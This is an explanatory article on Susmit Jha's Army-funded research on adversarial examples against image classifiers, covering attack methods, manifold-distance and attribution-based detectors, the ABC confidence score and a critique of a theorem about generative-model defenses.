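# Susmit Jha on adversarial examples and defenses based on the data manifold

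## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and the Army-funded research

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in image recognition in 2013, and researchers have since found it in malware classification and audio.

Susmit Jha published four papers on defenses against adversarial examples between 2018 and 2020, while he was a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory provided part of the funding, and several of his co-authors worked there. Jha and his colleagues built two detectors, which flag suspicious inputs without changing the classifier. They also examined a defense that moves an input back towards ordinary data before classifying it, and proved a theorem about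 one way it can fail.

### How the attacks work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph so that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's scale, the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record, and a person sees no difference between the two versions. Researchers write this limit as ε (epsilon), and an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε.

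An ε bound of this sort limits the largest change that a perturbation makes to any one entry of the input (the L∞ norm). In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also built attacks that minimize the number of altered pixels (L0) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs (L2). They warned that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

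Goodfellow and colleagues computed their perturbation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In *TRINITY*, a set of lecture slides, Jha (2019) compared the method with ordinary training. Training computes how the loss varies with the weights and adjusts them to lower it, while the attack computes how the loss varies with the pixels and adjusts those to raise it. FGSM does this in a single step, changing each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

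Such small steps are enough because there are so many of them. The basic operation inside a neural network is a weighted sum. If the sum has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. Larger images have a larger n, so the same ε raises the total more. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the total rises by 10.5, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

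Jha's experiments also used several attacks that were stronger or had different aims. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times and brings the result back within the ε limit whenever it goes outside. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015), looks for the nearest decision boundary, the border between regions that receive different labels, and moves the input across it. It finds the boundary by treating the classifier as linear near the input.

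The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a perturbation δ that is both small and effective. In the version that Jha, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, set out, the attacker minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2 + c \cdot \max\left(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where x′ is x + δ, Z gives the network's raw score for each label, and c sets the balance between the two aims. The difference inside the brackets is the lead of the correct label over its best rival. It turns negative once a wrong label wins, and the attacker gains nothing by pushing it below −κ. The constant κ (kappa) is the attack's confidence setting. At zero, the search tends to stop just across the decision boundary. A higher κ forces it further into the wrong region, usually at the price of a larger change.

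That setting matters for judging a detector. Jha, Jang and colleagues concentrated on PGD, arguing that a defense against it also protects against many other gradient-based attacks. That reasoning comes from work on training robust classifiers, and it is less convincing for detectors. PGD raises the loss as far as the perturbation limit allows, while CW with κ at zero aims only to cross the decision boundary, so its examples may be harder to detect. The researchers also found that adversarial examples lay further from ordinary data as the attack's confidence rose, which supports this possibility.

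Adversarial patches have no limit on how far each pixel may change. *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Tom Brown and colleagues, describes small images that an attacker can print and place in any scene to make a classifier report a label the attacker chose. The change is visible but covers only part of the picture. In an example that Jha's group used, a classifier labeled a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, as a "banana" once it carried a banana patch. The group also tested a similar method called LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise). As *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes, LaVAN's inventors aimed it at digital images.

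### The data manifold

An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers describe it. Almost every choice of those numbers looks like television static. The choices that give a recognizable 7 differ from one another in a few respects, such as slant and stroke thickness. The manifold assumption is that natural data in general lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs.

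In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) used two circles with the same center as one of their test cases (the two Jhas are Somesh Jha, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Susmit Jha). The outer circle, of radius 1, holds the data of one class, and the inner circle, of radius ½, holds the data of the other. Locating a point in the plane takes two numbers, but locating a point on a circle takes only one, an angle, so each circle is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. Points on either circle are on-manifold, and all other points in the plane are off-manifold.

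Suppose a classifier's boundary is at radius 0.9. The classifier labels every point on both circles correctly, but its boundary is too close to the outer circle. An attacker can move the outer circle's point at (1, 0) inward to (0.85, 0), which the classifier assigns to the inner class. The new point is off-manifold, 0.15 from the outer circle and 0.35 from the inner. A defender who knew the circles could flag the point because of the 0.15 gap, or could recover the right label by moving the point to the nearest place on either circle, which is (1, 0).

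All this depends on the classifier being right everywhere on the manifold. If its boundary had a dent that cut off a short arc of the outer circle, an attacker could slide a point along the circle into that arc. The point's distance to the manifold would stay at zero, and moving it to the nearest place on the manifold would not change it. Jang and colleagues state that misclassified points must lie off the manifold if the classifier separates the classes' manifolds.

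Other researchers had already described cases where it fails. Reuben Feinman and colleagues, whose account Jha and colleagues summarized in 2018, distinguished three kinds of adversarial example. The first lies far from the data manifold. The second lies in a pocket of the wrong class's part of the manifold, well away from the decision boundary. The third lies close to the boundary and near the manifolds of two classes. Distance from the manifold is a good warning sign for the first kind but a poor one for the second.

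In practice, nobody has the equation for the manifold of photographs, so a defender has to estimate it from samples. Any mistakes in the estimate carry over into the defense.

### Four responses to an attack

One response is to train a more robust classifier, usually by adding adversarial examples to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way and cut its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later extended the method by training networks to minimize the loss under the worst perturbation that an attack can find within ε.

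A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and only flags inputs on which the classifier's answer should not be trusted. Jha and colleagues argued in 2018 that detection is a more tractable goal than repairing the model. It is also a more modest goal, because someone must still decide what to do with a flagged input, and every detector also flags some share of ordinary inputs, called its false-alarm rate.

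Projection defenses try to repair the input by moving it to the nearest point on an estimated data manifold, then classify that point. The estimate usually comes from a generative model, which turns random vectors, called latent vectors, into samples resembling the data. Invert-and-classify (INC), the defense that Jang and colleagues studied, works this way.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated bound alters the model's output on a given input. Carlini and Wagner explained that a proof establishes a minimum level of robustness but is much harder to obtain than the result of an attack. A successful attack shows only that a network is no more robust than a certain level, and a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. Susmit Jha had experience with proofs of this kind, having helped write Sherlock, a program released in 2018 that computes the range of outputs a neural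 network can produce over a given range of inputs. Yet Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) noted in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* that the principled methods of the time covered only perturbations under a norm bound. A proof about changes of at most ε per pixel, for example, offers no assurance against a sticker. *PatchCleanser* has since offered a certified defense against patches.

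A defense without a proof has to be tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs inputs to defeat both it and the classifier. The published forms of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW target only the classifier, but an attack can be made adaptive by adding the detector's score to the quantity it minimizes. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a test of a version of CW that targets both a classifier and a detector that measures how densely training data surround an input. With κ at 0, the altered images got past the density detector but failed a separate check on the classifier's confidence, and with κ at 5, none got past the density detector. Attacking both can therefore be harder than attacking the classifier alone, though when one combined attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

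### Jha, the Army and the four papers

Jha came to this subject from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. He took his doctorate at Berkeley and worked at Intel and United Technologies before joining SRI in October 2016. Based on the dates on his own page, *Susmit Jha*, he was a senior staff scientist there when the Army work began. He later became a technical director. In August 2025 he moved to DARPA, the U.S. Defense Department's research agency, as a program manager in its Information Innovation Office, according to the agency's profile, *Susmit Jha*.

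The Army's funding came through the Internet of Battlefield Things Collaborative Research Alliance, which the Army Research Laboratory announced in October 2017. The alliance studies networks of sensors, devices and software for use in combat. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign leads it, and its other members include SRI and several universities. The University of Illinois reported an award of $25 million for the first five years of a possible ten, and the alliance's website, IoBT REIGN, lists meetings up to March 2025. The papers from MILCOM, NeurIPS and the main ICLR conference list the Army agreement, W911NF-17-2-0196, in their acknowledgments.

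The four papers came out in this order:

1. At MILCOM 2018, a military communications conference, Jha, Jang and colleagues proposed to flag an input by its distance from the manifold of the training data.
2. At a workshop of ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed to blank out the pixels that contributed most to a decision and see whether the label changes.
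3. At NeurIPS 2019, another machine-learning conference, Jha, Raj and colleagues developed that idea into a score, attribution-based confidence (ABC), which is the share of altered copies of an input that keep the original label.
4. At ICLR 2020, Jang, Somesh Jha and Susmit Jha showed that a generative model can misrepresent the shape of the data manifold, and measured the damage to INC.

Brian Jalaian of the Army Research Laboratory co-authored the MILCOM, workshop and NeurIPS papers. His Army colleagues Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami also co-authored the two about attribution, as did Sumit Kumar Jha, then at the University of Central Florida. The ICLR 2020 paper has no Army co-author, but the alliance's agreement helped support Susmit Jha and an SRI internship for Uyeong Jang, the paper's first author. The National Science Foundation also helped fund the three papers that cite the Army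 agreement, and the NeurIPS paper acknowledges DARPA, the Air Force and the Royal Bank of Canada as well.

The U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* (2017) announced the alliance and explained the Army's reasons by describing a future battlefield "where deception will be the norm", full of connected devices belonging to friends, enemies and bystanders. A classifier working there would receive inputs that an enemy had influenced.

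A second announcement, the U.S. Army's *Army researchers measure reliability, confidence for next-gen AI* (2020), covered the ABC score itself. Jalaian said it could be used in command and control, precision fire and decision support. He also found it convenient because it could be added as an extra block to the Army's existing neural networks and did not require their training data.

He also gave a technical reason. He said the earlier work had brought "some success" but no way to detect the strongest attacks, and he singled out patches. The 2019 workshop paper had already tested masking on patches, so his description of the gap best fits the 2018 manifold detector. When he spoke in March 2020, Army researchers were still working with the Army's test and evaluation staff on software to measure the confidence of its algorithms.

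## Two ways to detect an adversarial input

According to *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020), the leading detectors mostly rely on one of two differences between adversarial examples and ordinary inputs. Adversarial examples tend to lie at an unusual distance from ordinary data, and small further changes to them tend to alter the classifier's label. Susmit Jha and his colleagues built a detector in 2018 that measures distance, and the two methods they published in 2019 alter the input and check whether the label changes.

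### Distance from the training data

The 2018 detector estimates the data manifold from the training samples, then flags any new input that lies too far from it. There are several ways to estimate the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), from another group, approximates it around each image x using the image's 50 nearest neighbors in the data. The distance is then ‖x − π(x)‖₂, where π(x) is the closest point to x on that approximation. This distance clearly separated ordinary adversarial examples from test images on three collections of letters, characters and clothing, which independently supports the premise of Jha's detector. Reuben Feinman and colleagues had started from the same premise in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), reasoning that a perturbation which does not meaningfully change a picture must push it off the manifold.

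Since the distance grew with the attack's confidence, Jha and colleagues concluded that the examples most likely to fool a classifier are also the easiest to detect. But catching low-confidence examples requires a lower threshold, which also flags more ordinary inputs.

Jha and colleagues pointed out that the design doesn't change the training data, the training process or the trained network, so a defender can add it to a network that is already robust. It needs no labels, and unlike detectors that train a second network to recognize attacks, it needs no adversarial examples to learn from. The researchers argued that those detectors, and ones built on hand-picked statistics, generalize poorly from one attack to another. They expected theirs to do better because it isn't trained on any attack, though their own work concentrated on PGD.

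Where a defender measures distance may also matter. *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2019) presents a detector that looks for outliers among a network's internal representations of its inputs, and its results also support the manifold explanation. But in *PASA* (2024), Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues found a difference between datasets when they plotted internal features of 10,000 images in two dimensions. FGSM examples made from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, mostly fell outside the ordinary images, while those made from MNIST digits fell among them. Such plots distort distances, so this is weak evidence against a distance test on MNIST, but it is a reason to test the method separately on each kind of data.

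A distance detector also needs training data, or at least a good sample of similar data. An organization that receives only a finished network may have neither.

### Masking the pixels behind a decision

The detector in the 2019 workshop paper needs only the trained classifier and the input. It starts by giving each pixel an attribution, a number for how much the pixel contributed to the decision. Jha and colleagues computed these with Integrated Gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017:

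$$A_j(x) = (x_j - x^b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^b + \alpha(x - x^b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the network's score for the label it chose, and xᵇ is a baseline input, usually an all-black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the image brightens from black to normal. The gradient at each stage is the rate at which the score changes as pixel j brightens. The integral averages those rates, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. The attributions sum to the difference between the network's score on the image and its score on the baseline.

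The detector then ranks the pixels with positive attribution, blacks out the top few and runs the classifier again. If the label stays the same, it blacks out more. An input whose label changes early is suspicious. The researchers reason that an attack works through a few very influential pixels, while an ordinary photograph contains plenty of other evidence for its label. In the picture of the yawl, the pixels showing the people on board were among the most influential. After the researchers added the banana patch, most of the blacked-out pixels were in the patch.

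According to a theorem in the workshop paper, if masking some subset of the top pixels changes the label, then masking all of them changes it too, so the defender needs only one test. The proof assumes that the model is monotonic, meaning roughly that removing pixels with positive attribution can only weaken the label. Neural networks need not be monotonic, since removing one pixel can change how much another contributes, so the single test is better treated as a rule of thumb.

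Jha and colleagues tested masking on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the share of images whose label changed.

| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| CW | 53% | 97% |

Masking affects adversarial examples more than ordinary images, but the size of the gap varies a lot. CW examples were the hardest to detect on MNIST and the easiest on ImageNet. CW and DeepFool attacks can stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance may change the label back. This could make their examples easier to detect, which fits the ImageNet results but not the MNIST results.

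Patches gave the strongest results. The researchers applied each patch to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept those that fooled Inception v3, an image classifier. The banana patch fooled it on 347 photographs, a toaster patch on 376 and a LaVAN baseball patch on 747. Masking the top 0.4% then changed the label on 99.71%, 98.14% and 99.20% of these, respectively, so the method missed only one banana image. Smaller patches, which an attacker can fit on more surfaces, were easier to detect because they concentrate the attribution more.

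### What the false alarms cost

One unaltered ImageNet photograph in three also changed its label at the 0.4% setting. These false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are adversarial. At the 97% detection rate for CW, the detector catches 97 of them, but it also flags 33% of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, or 3,267. About 3% of its 3,364 alarms are then real. At the 71% rate for PGD, about 2% are.

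This share of correct alarms is the detector's precision, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) defines as true positives divided by all positives. Milder masking raises precision, but it remains too low. Masking the top 10% on MNIST changed the label on 6% of ordinary digits. Even if that setting caught every attack, about 14% of the alarms would be real when 1% of inputs are adversarial. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1%.

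Some of these alarms may still be useful, because a fragile label can also be a sign of an ordinary classifier mistake, but the published percentages do not separate those cases. The consequences of an alarm matter too. Bloomfield and colleagues, in a report for the British defense laboratory Dstl, discuss systems with a safe fallback, such as a vehicle that slows down and stops when its classifier is unsure. They point out that a system could avoid every confident mistake by never being confident, but it would then be very safe and very ineffective. A vehicle that stopped for a third of ordinary scenes would be close to that extreme.

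### Attribution-based confidence

ABC, the score in the NeurIPS paper, replaces the fixed order of masking with random sampling. Jha and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the input x and record the label.
2. Compute the attribution A_j of every feature x_j.
3. Make S altered copies of the input, choosing which features to reset to the baseline with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

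4. Report the share of copies that keep the original label.

In a small example, a classifier's score is 6x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, and the label holds as long as the score is above 5. The baseline is 0 and all three features equal 1, so the score is 10. The ratios A_j/x_j are the weights 6, 3 and 1, which give selection probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper's pseudocode is ambiguous about how many features each copy resets, so this example resets exactly one. Resetting the first feature lowers the score to 4 and changes the label. Resetting the second leaves 7 and resetting the third leaves 9, so the label holds in both cases. The expected ABC is therefore 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4.

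Choosing the feature at random would give an expected score of two thirds. Attribution makes the test stricter because more of the samples change features that are likely to matter. This also saves effort in an image with many thousands of pixels, where most random changes would have no effect. With weights of 4, 3 and 3, the total score would again be 10, but resetting any one feature would leave at least 6, and ABC would be 1. A low ABC therefore identifies decisions that depend on a few features.

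The paper's Theorem 1 is meant to justify the ratio A_j/x_j. It holds that this ratio approximates the sensitivity of the network's output to feature j. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives A_j = x_j g_j, where g_j is the average gradient along the path from black to the full image. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_j} = g_j + x_j\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_j}$$

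Jha and colleagues assume the linear part dominates, so they drop the last term, which leaves g_j, or A_j/x_j. They connect this to the output through the rule that attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline.

The approximation is exact for a weighted sum like the one above but can fail elsewhere. For example, if an output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, the attribution at x = 2 is 1 and the ratio is ½, yet a small change in x doesn't change the output. The theorem also concerns small changes, whereas the algorithm resets a feature all the way to the baseline. In a weighted sum, this reset changes the score by A_j, not by A_j/x_j. Because the algorithm divides by x_j, it will often choose a faint pixel with a large weight, even though blacking it out hardly affects the score.

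To test ABC, the researchers trained a network on MNIST digits and gave it images from other datasets, for which any digit label would be wrong. A defender who accepted only images with ABC scores above 0.85 would have rejected about 30% of the MNIST digits, yet accepted 19% of the clothing images in FashionMNIST and 26% of the letters in notMNIST. ABC can miss an unfamiliar image that lies well inside a region where the label is stable.

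The score also fell, along with the network's accuracy, as the researchers rotated digits by up to 50 degrees. It was lower under FGSM and PGD on MNIST, under all four digital attacks on ImageNet, and for most images with patches. The researchers plotted these results as score distributions but did not give a detection rate at a chosen false-alarm rate, so ABC is hard to rank against other detectors.

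### The NeurIPS reviews

The reviewers of Jha and colleagues' NeurIPS paper liked its central idea, but one had several doubts about the details. This reviewer found Theorem 1 suspicious because Integrated Gradients is known to assign attribution to features whose gradient has fallen to zero, as in the flat example above. In their published response, the researchers said that attributions also level off, but at a non-zero value, and that they had deliberately approximated the change in attribution as linear to avoid the problem. The reviewer accepted most of the derivation but still questioned the dropped term. They added that the method did not need the theorem, since people would readily accept that changing unimportant features rarely changes the output.

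That seems right. The case for ABC rests on its experiments, and a faulty theorem would mainly affect the choice of sampling rule.

The same reviewer objected to the all-black baseline. A black pixel already equals its baseline value, so its attribution is always zero, even when the blackness matters, as in the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, which is much of what distinguishes it from a 9. The reviewer suggested averaging over several baselines, as a related attribution method called DeepSHAP does. When the researchers tried DeepSHAP, it did slightly better than Integrated Gradients on FashionMNIST and notMNIST, and plain gradients did worse than both. The result supports the reviewer's suggestion, although DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients differ in more than their baselines.

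The most practical doubt was whether ABC improves on Platt scaling, an older technique that uses labeled data held back from training to convert a network's raw scores into more realistic probabilities. Jha and colleagues added a comparison on rotated digits. The reviewer read it as showing that Platt scaling also lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and was not convinced that ABC did better. ABC's main advantage is that it needs no held-back data, but the reviewer noted that most developers have such data anyway. The reviewer kept the rating at "marginally above acceptance threshold" and suggested combining the two methods' scores.

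Another reviewer doubted that attributions on ImageNet are concentrated enough for the sampling to help. The researchers replied with a plot showing that a few pixels had much higher attributions than the rest. The reviewer continued to recommend acceptance, and the summary published by NeurIPS (2019) described the ideas as novel and well supported.

The objection about held-back data matters less to the Army, which wanted a score it could add to existing networks without their training data. It is still unclear whether ABC is the best choice for anyone who has that data.

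### Later uses and tests

In *Attribution-Based Confidence (ABC) for Deep Learning Models* (Jha, 2019), a poster for a National Science Foundation meeting, Jha proposed a use for the confidence score beyond flagging attacks. Machines with learned components would pass the score to their control software, which would then take the uncertainty into account.

Some of his co-authors, including Steven Fernandes, Sunny Raj and Sumit Kumar Jha, applied ABC to deepfakes in 2020, according to an abstract in the bibliography of CPS-VO, an online archive for research on cyber-physical systems. They trained a network only on original videos, and the originals then scored above 0.94. This separates real from fake well only if few fakes also score that high.

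Susmit Jha and others at SRI used attributions to look for Trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a network during training and later activates with a trigger. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) traced the behavior to a few neurons with abnormally high attribution for the wrong decision. Jha connected this work to ABC in a later set of slides, *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, because triggers and adversarial perturbations both seemed to concentrate attribution. The slides also list saturation, the flattening that had troubled the NeurIPS reviewer, among the difficulties with Integrated Gradients. His group proposed a different kind of network that includes random noise and gives smoother attributions.

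Researchers still measure how concentrated a network's attributions are when they evaluate its safety. *TriGuard* (2025) combines such a measure with formal verification and a score for how much attributions drift. In tests on three datasets and five network designs, some networks that passed verification still gave unstable attributions. *TriGuard* did not test ABC, but its results support using attributions alongside other checks.

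PASA, a 2024 detector from Bhusal and colleagues, is a closer comparison, although ABC was not among the four detectors they tested it against. PASA adds random noise to an input and measures how much the network's raw scores and its Integrated Gradients attributions change. The researchers set its thresholds on ordinary images to give false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% or 10%, compared with the 19% and 33% in the table of masking results.

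On MNIST, adversarial examples reacted more strongly to the noise than ordinary digits, as the reasoning behind ABC suggests. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ordinary images reacted more strongly. Bhusal and colleagues suggested that ordinary photographs lie close to decision boundaries, while strong attacks push an image far beyond them. They also found that positive attribution was spread over more pixels in adversarial ImageNet images than in ordinary ones, the opposite of the concentration that Jha and colleagues had described.

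The two sets of results can both be correct, because noise disturbs every pixel and masking removes only the most influential ones. But they show that whether instability indicates an attack depends on the data and on how the detector disturbs the input. For example, PASA barely beat chance against CW on MNIST, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.98 on CIFAR-10 with one of the two networks tested. Masking also did worst against CW on MNIST and best against it on photographs.

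## How errors in the learned model of the data weaken the defense

Invert-and-classify (INC) is a defense meant to repair inputs instead of flagging them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced the name in 2017, and Defense-GAN, from 2018, works the same way.

The defender first trains a generative model G on ordinary data. INC then handles each input x̂ as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector z and compute the sample G(z).
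2. Adjust z in small gradient steps so that G(z) moves closer to x̂.
3. After a fixed number of steps, give the final sample to the classifier in place of x̂.

If G could produce exactly the points on the data manifold, a perfect search would return the nearest one, as in the two-circles example.

Jang and colleagues built their version on Real NVP, a reversible generative model. Its latent vectors have as many dimensions as the data, and every point in the input space comes from exactly one of them. This creates a problem, because some z always reproduces x̂ exactly, and a search for the smallest distance would return the input unchanged. The researchers therefore added a penalty for unlikely latent vectors:

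$$z^* = \arg\min_z \Big[ d(G(z), \hat{x}) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\max} - p_Z(z)\big) \Big]$$

Here d is the distance, p_Z is the probability density of the latent vectors, p_max is its highest value, and α is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 1. INC classifies G(z*).

### Data in separate pieces

Jang and colleagues studied what happens when the data manifold has several separate pieces, such as one for each class, but the latent vectors come from a single Gaussian, which forms one connected blob. A continuous G can bend and stretch the blob but can't tear it. If one part of the blob produces the outer circle and another produces the inner circle, the latent vectors between them must produce points in the gap.

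How much this matters depends on how often the model produces such points. Real data are noisy too, so they also have some small probability of landing in the gap. To compare the two, the researchers used superlevel sets. For a density p and a threshold λ, the superlevel set contains every point where the density is at least λ:

$$L_{p,\lambda} = \{x : p(x) \ge \lambda\}$$

The region where the density is above a well-chosen threshold should look like a slightly thickened copy of the data manifold, with one piece for each class.

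Theorem 1 gives conditions for this. The class-wise distance d_cw is the smallest distance between points on different classes' manifolds (0.5 for the two circles). Suppose the noise around each manifold point has density of at least λ out to a radius ε, and let ω_ε be the smallest share of the data's source points within ε of any manifold point. Let λ* be a threshold no higher than ω_ε·λ, and let δ* be the distance beyond which the noise density is always below λ*. If d_cw is greater than 2δ*, the superlevel set at λ* contains the whole manifold, and no connected piece of it contains more than one class.

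In the proof, at least a fraction ω_ε of the source points lie near each manifold point, and each of these contributes density of at least λ, so the total density there is at least λ*. At a point further than δ* from the manifold, every source contributes less than λ*, so the point falls outside the set. The set therefore fits inside a band of width δ* around each class, and the bands can't touch if the classes are more than 2δ* apart.

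The two circles satisfy these conditions at the experiments' noise level, a standard deviation of 0.05. With equally common classes and ε at 0.05, ω_ελ is about 0.31, well above a threshold of 0.01. That threshold gives a δ* of about 0.21, so 2δ* is about 0.42, which is less than the gap of 0.5.

Theorem 2 is about the generative model. Suppose the latent distribution is a mixture of n_Z Gaussians, the data manifold has n_X pieces, and G is continuous. According to the theorem,

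$$n_Z < n_X \;\Rightarrow\; L^{X}_{\lambda^*} \text{ and } L^{G(Z)}_{\lambda^*} \text{ have different numbers of connected pieces,}$$

where X stands for the real data and G(Z) for the model's samples. Corollary 1 adds that some point lies in the model's superlevel set but outside the data's. The model would then bridge a gap between classes, and INC could return a point on the bridge.

### Where the proof fails

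The proof of Theorem 2 starts from the fact that a mixture of n_Z Gaussians never has a superlevel set with more than n_Z pieces. A continuous G can't split a piece, so the model's superlevel set also has at most n_Z pieces. The data's superlevel set has at least n_X pieces, so the two sets have different numbers of pieces.

The middle step assumes that the model's superlevel set is the image under G of the latent superlevel set at the same threshold. The paper's appendix repeats this assumption when it extends the theorem to other features of shape. But G also changes the density wherever it stretches or squeezes space. For a reversible G,

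$$p_{G(Z)}(G(z)) = \frac{p_Z(z)}{|\det J_G(z)|}$$

where the Jacobian determinant in the denominator is the factor by which G enlarges a tiny region around z. Jang and colleagues used this formula to train their models, but the proof leaves the factor out. If G stretches the middle of the blob far enough, the density there can fall below any threshold.

A one-dimensional example that isn't in the paper shows that Theorem 2 is false as stated. Let the data be an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centered at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The manifold is the two points −3 and 3, so n_X is 2. Let the latent distribution be one standard Gaussian, so n_Z is 1. Let G be the increasing function that maps each percentile of the latent distribution to the same percentile of the data distribution. This G is continuous and reproduces the data distribution exactly, so the two superlevel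 sets are identical.

At a threshold of 0.1, for instance, the latent superlevel set runs from about −1.66 to 1.66. Its image under G is a single interval from about −3.13 to 3.13, which the proof treats as the model's superlevel set. The model's actual superlevel set consists of two short intervals around −3 and 3, each extending about 0.24 to either side.

The price is an extraordinarily steep G. Its slope at zero is the latent density there divided by the data density:

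$$G'(0) = \frac{p_Z(0)}{p_X(0)} = 0.1\,e^{450} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{194}$$

No trained network would have such a slope. The theorem needs an extra condition that limits how steeply G can stretch space.

The same example shows a weakness in the INC formula, which penalizes an unlikely z rather than an unlikely G(z). Suppose the input is 0, halfway between the clusters. G produces it from z = 0, the most likely latent value, so both the distance and the penalty are zero. The exact solution therefore leaves the input unchanged, even though the generative model is perfect. The center of the right-hand cluster comes from a z of about 0.67 and incurs a small penalty. A search in finite steps would almost certainly jump over the tiny range of z that produces the gap between the clusters, but that range is wider when G is less steep.

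Two other steps need repair, although they matter less. The claim that n_Z Gaussians give at most n_Z pieces holds in one dimension but not in general. *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (Okuno and Kabata, 2026) describes a known arrangement of three equal Gaussians at the corners of an equilateral triangle that has a fourth peak in the middle. It also proves that three Gaussians with the same covariance never have more than eight peaks. Extra peaks don't arise with a single Gaussian, or with the widely spaced ones in Jang's experiments.

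Corollary 1 also assumes that the model covers all the data. A model that generates only a narrow cluster around 3 has one piece where the data have two, but it generates no points between those two pieces. INC would then move every input from the missing class into the wrong one, which is a worse failure than the one the corollary describes.

### How much stretching is realistic

Later work supplies the missing condition through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two points. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, studied models that turn a standard Gaussian into data with one deterministic network. They proved that if such a network g exactly reproduces an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviation σ, then

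$$\operatorname{Lip}(g) \ge \sigma \exp\left(\frac{\|m_2 - m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

With means 6 apart and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1e⁴⁵⁰. This equals the slope in the example above, so no function with a smaller slope could work.

They also bounded the error of a model with a limited Lipschitz constant when the data lie on two separate manifolds without noise. For two equally likely classes a distance D apart,

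$$d_{TV} \ge \Phi\left(\frac{D}{2\operatorname{Lip}(g)}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, and d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the data give to any one set of outcomes. For the two circles, with D at 0.5, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has an error of at least 10%, and one with a constant of 10 has an error of at least 1%. This is a sounder basis for the warning about INC than Theorem 2, because it says how large the mismatch must be.

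Similar limits apply to normalizing flows, the family of reversible models that includes Real NVP. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that a flow can closely match data whose topology differs from that of its latent distribution only if the flow or its inverse stretches space a great deal. Most flows used in practice don't explicitly limit this stretching. But *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (2021) notes that models with small Lipschitz constants are more stable in training and less prone to numerical errors. Developers of large image generators such as BigGAN also limit stretching with spectral normalization, according to *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022).

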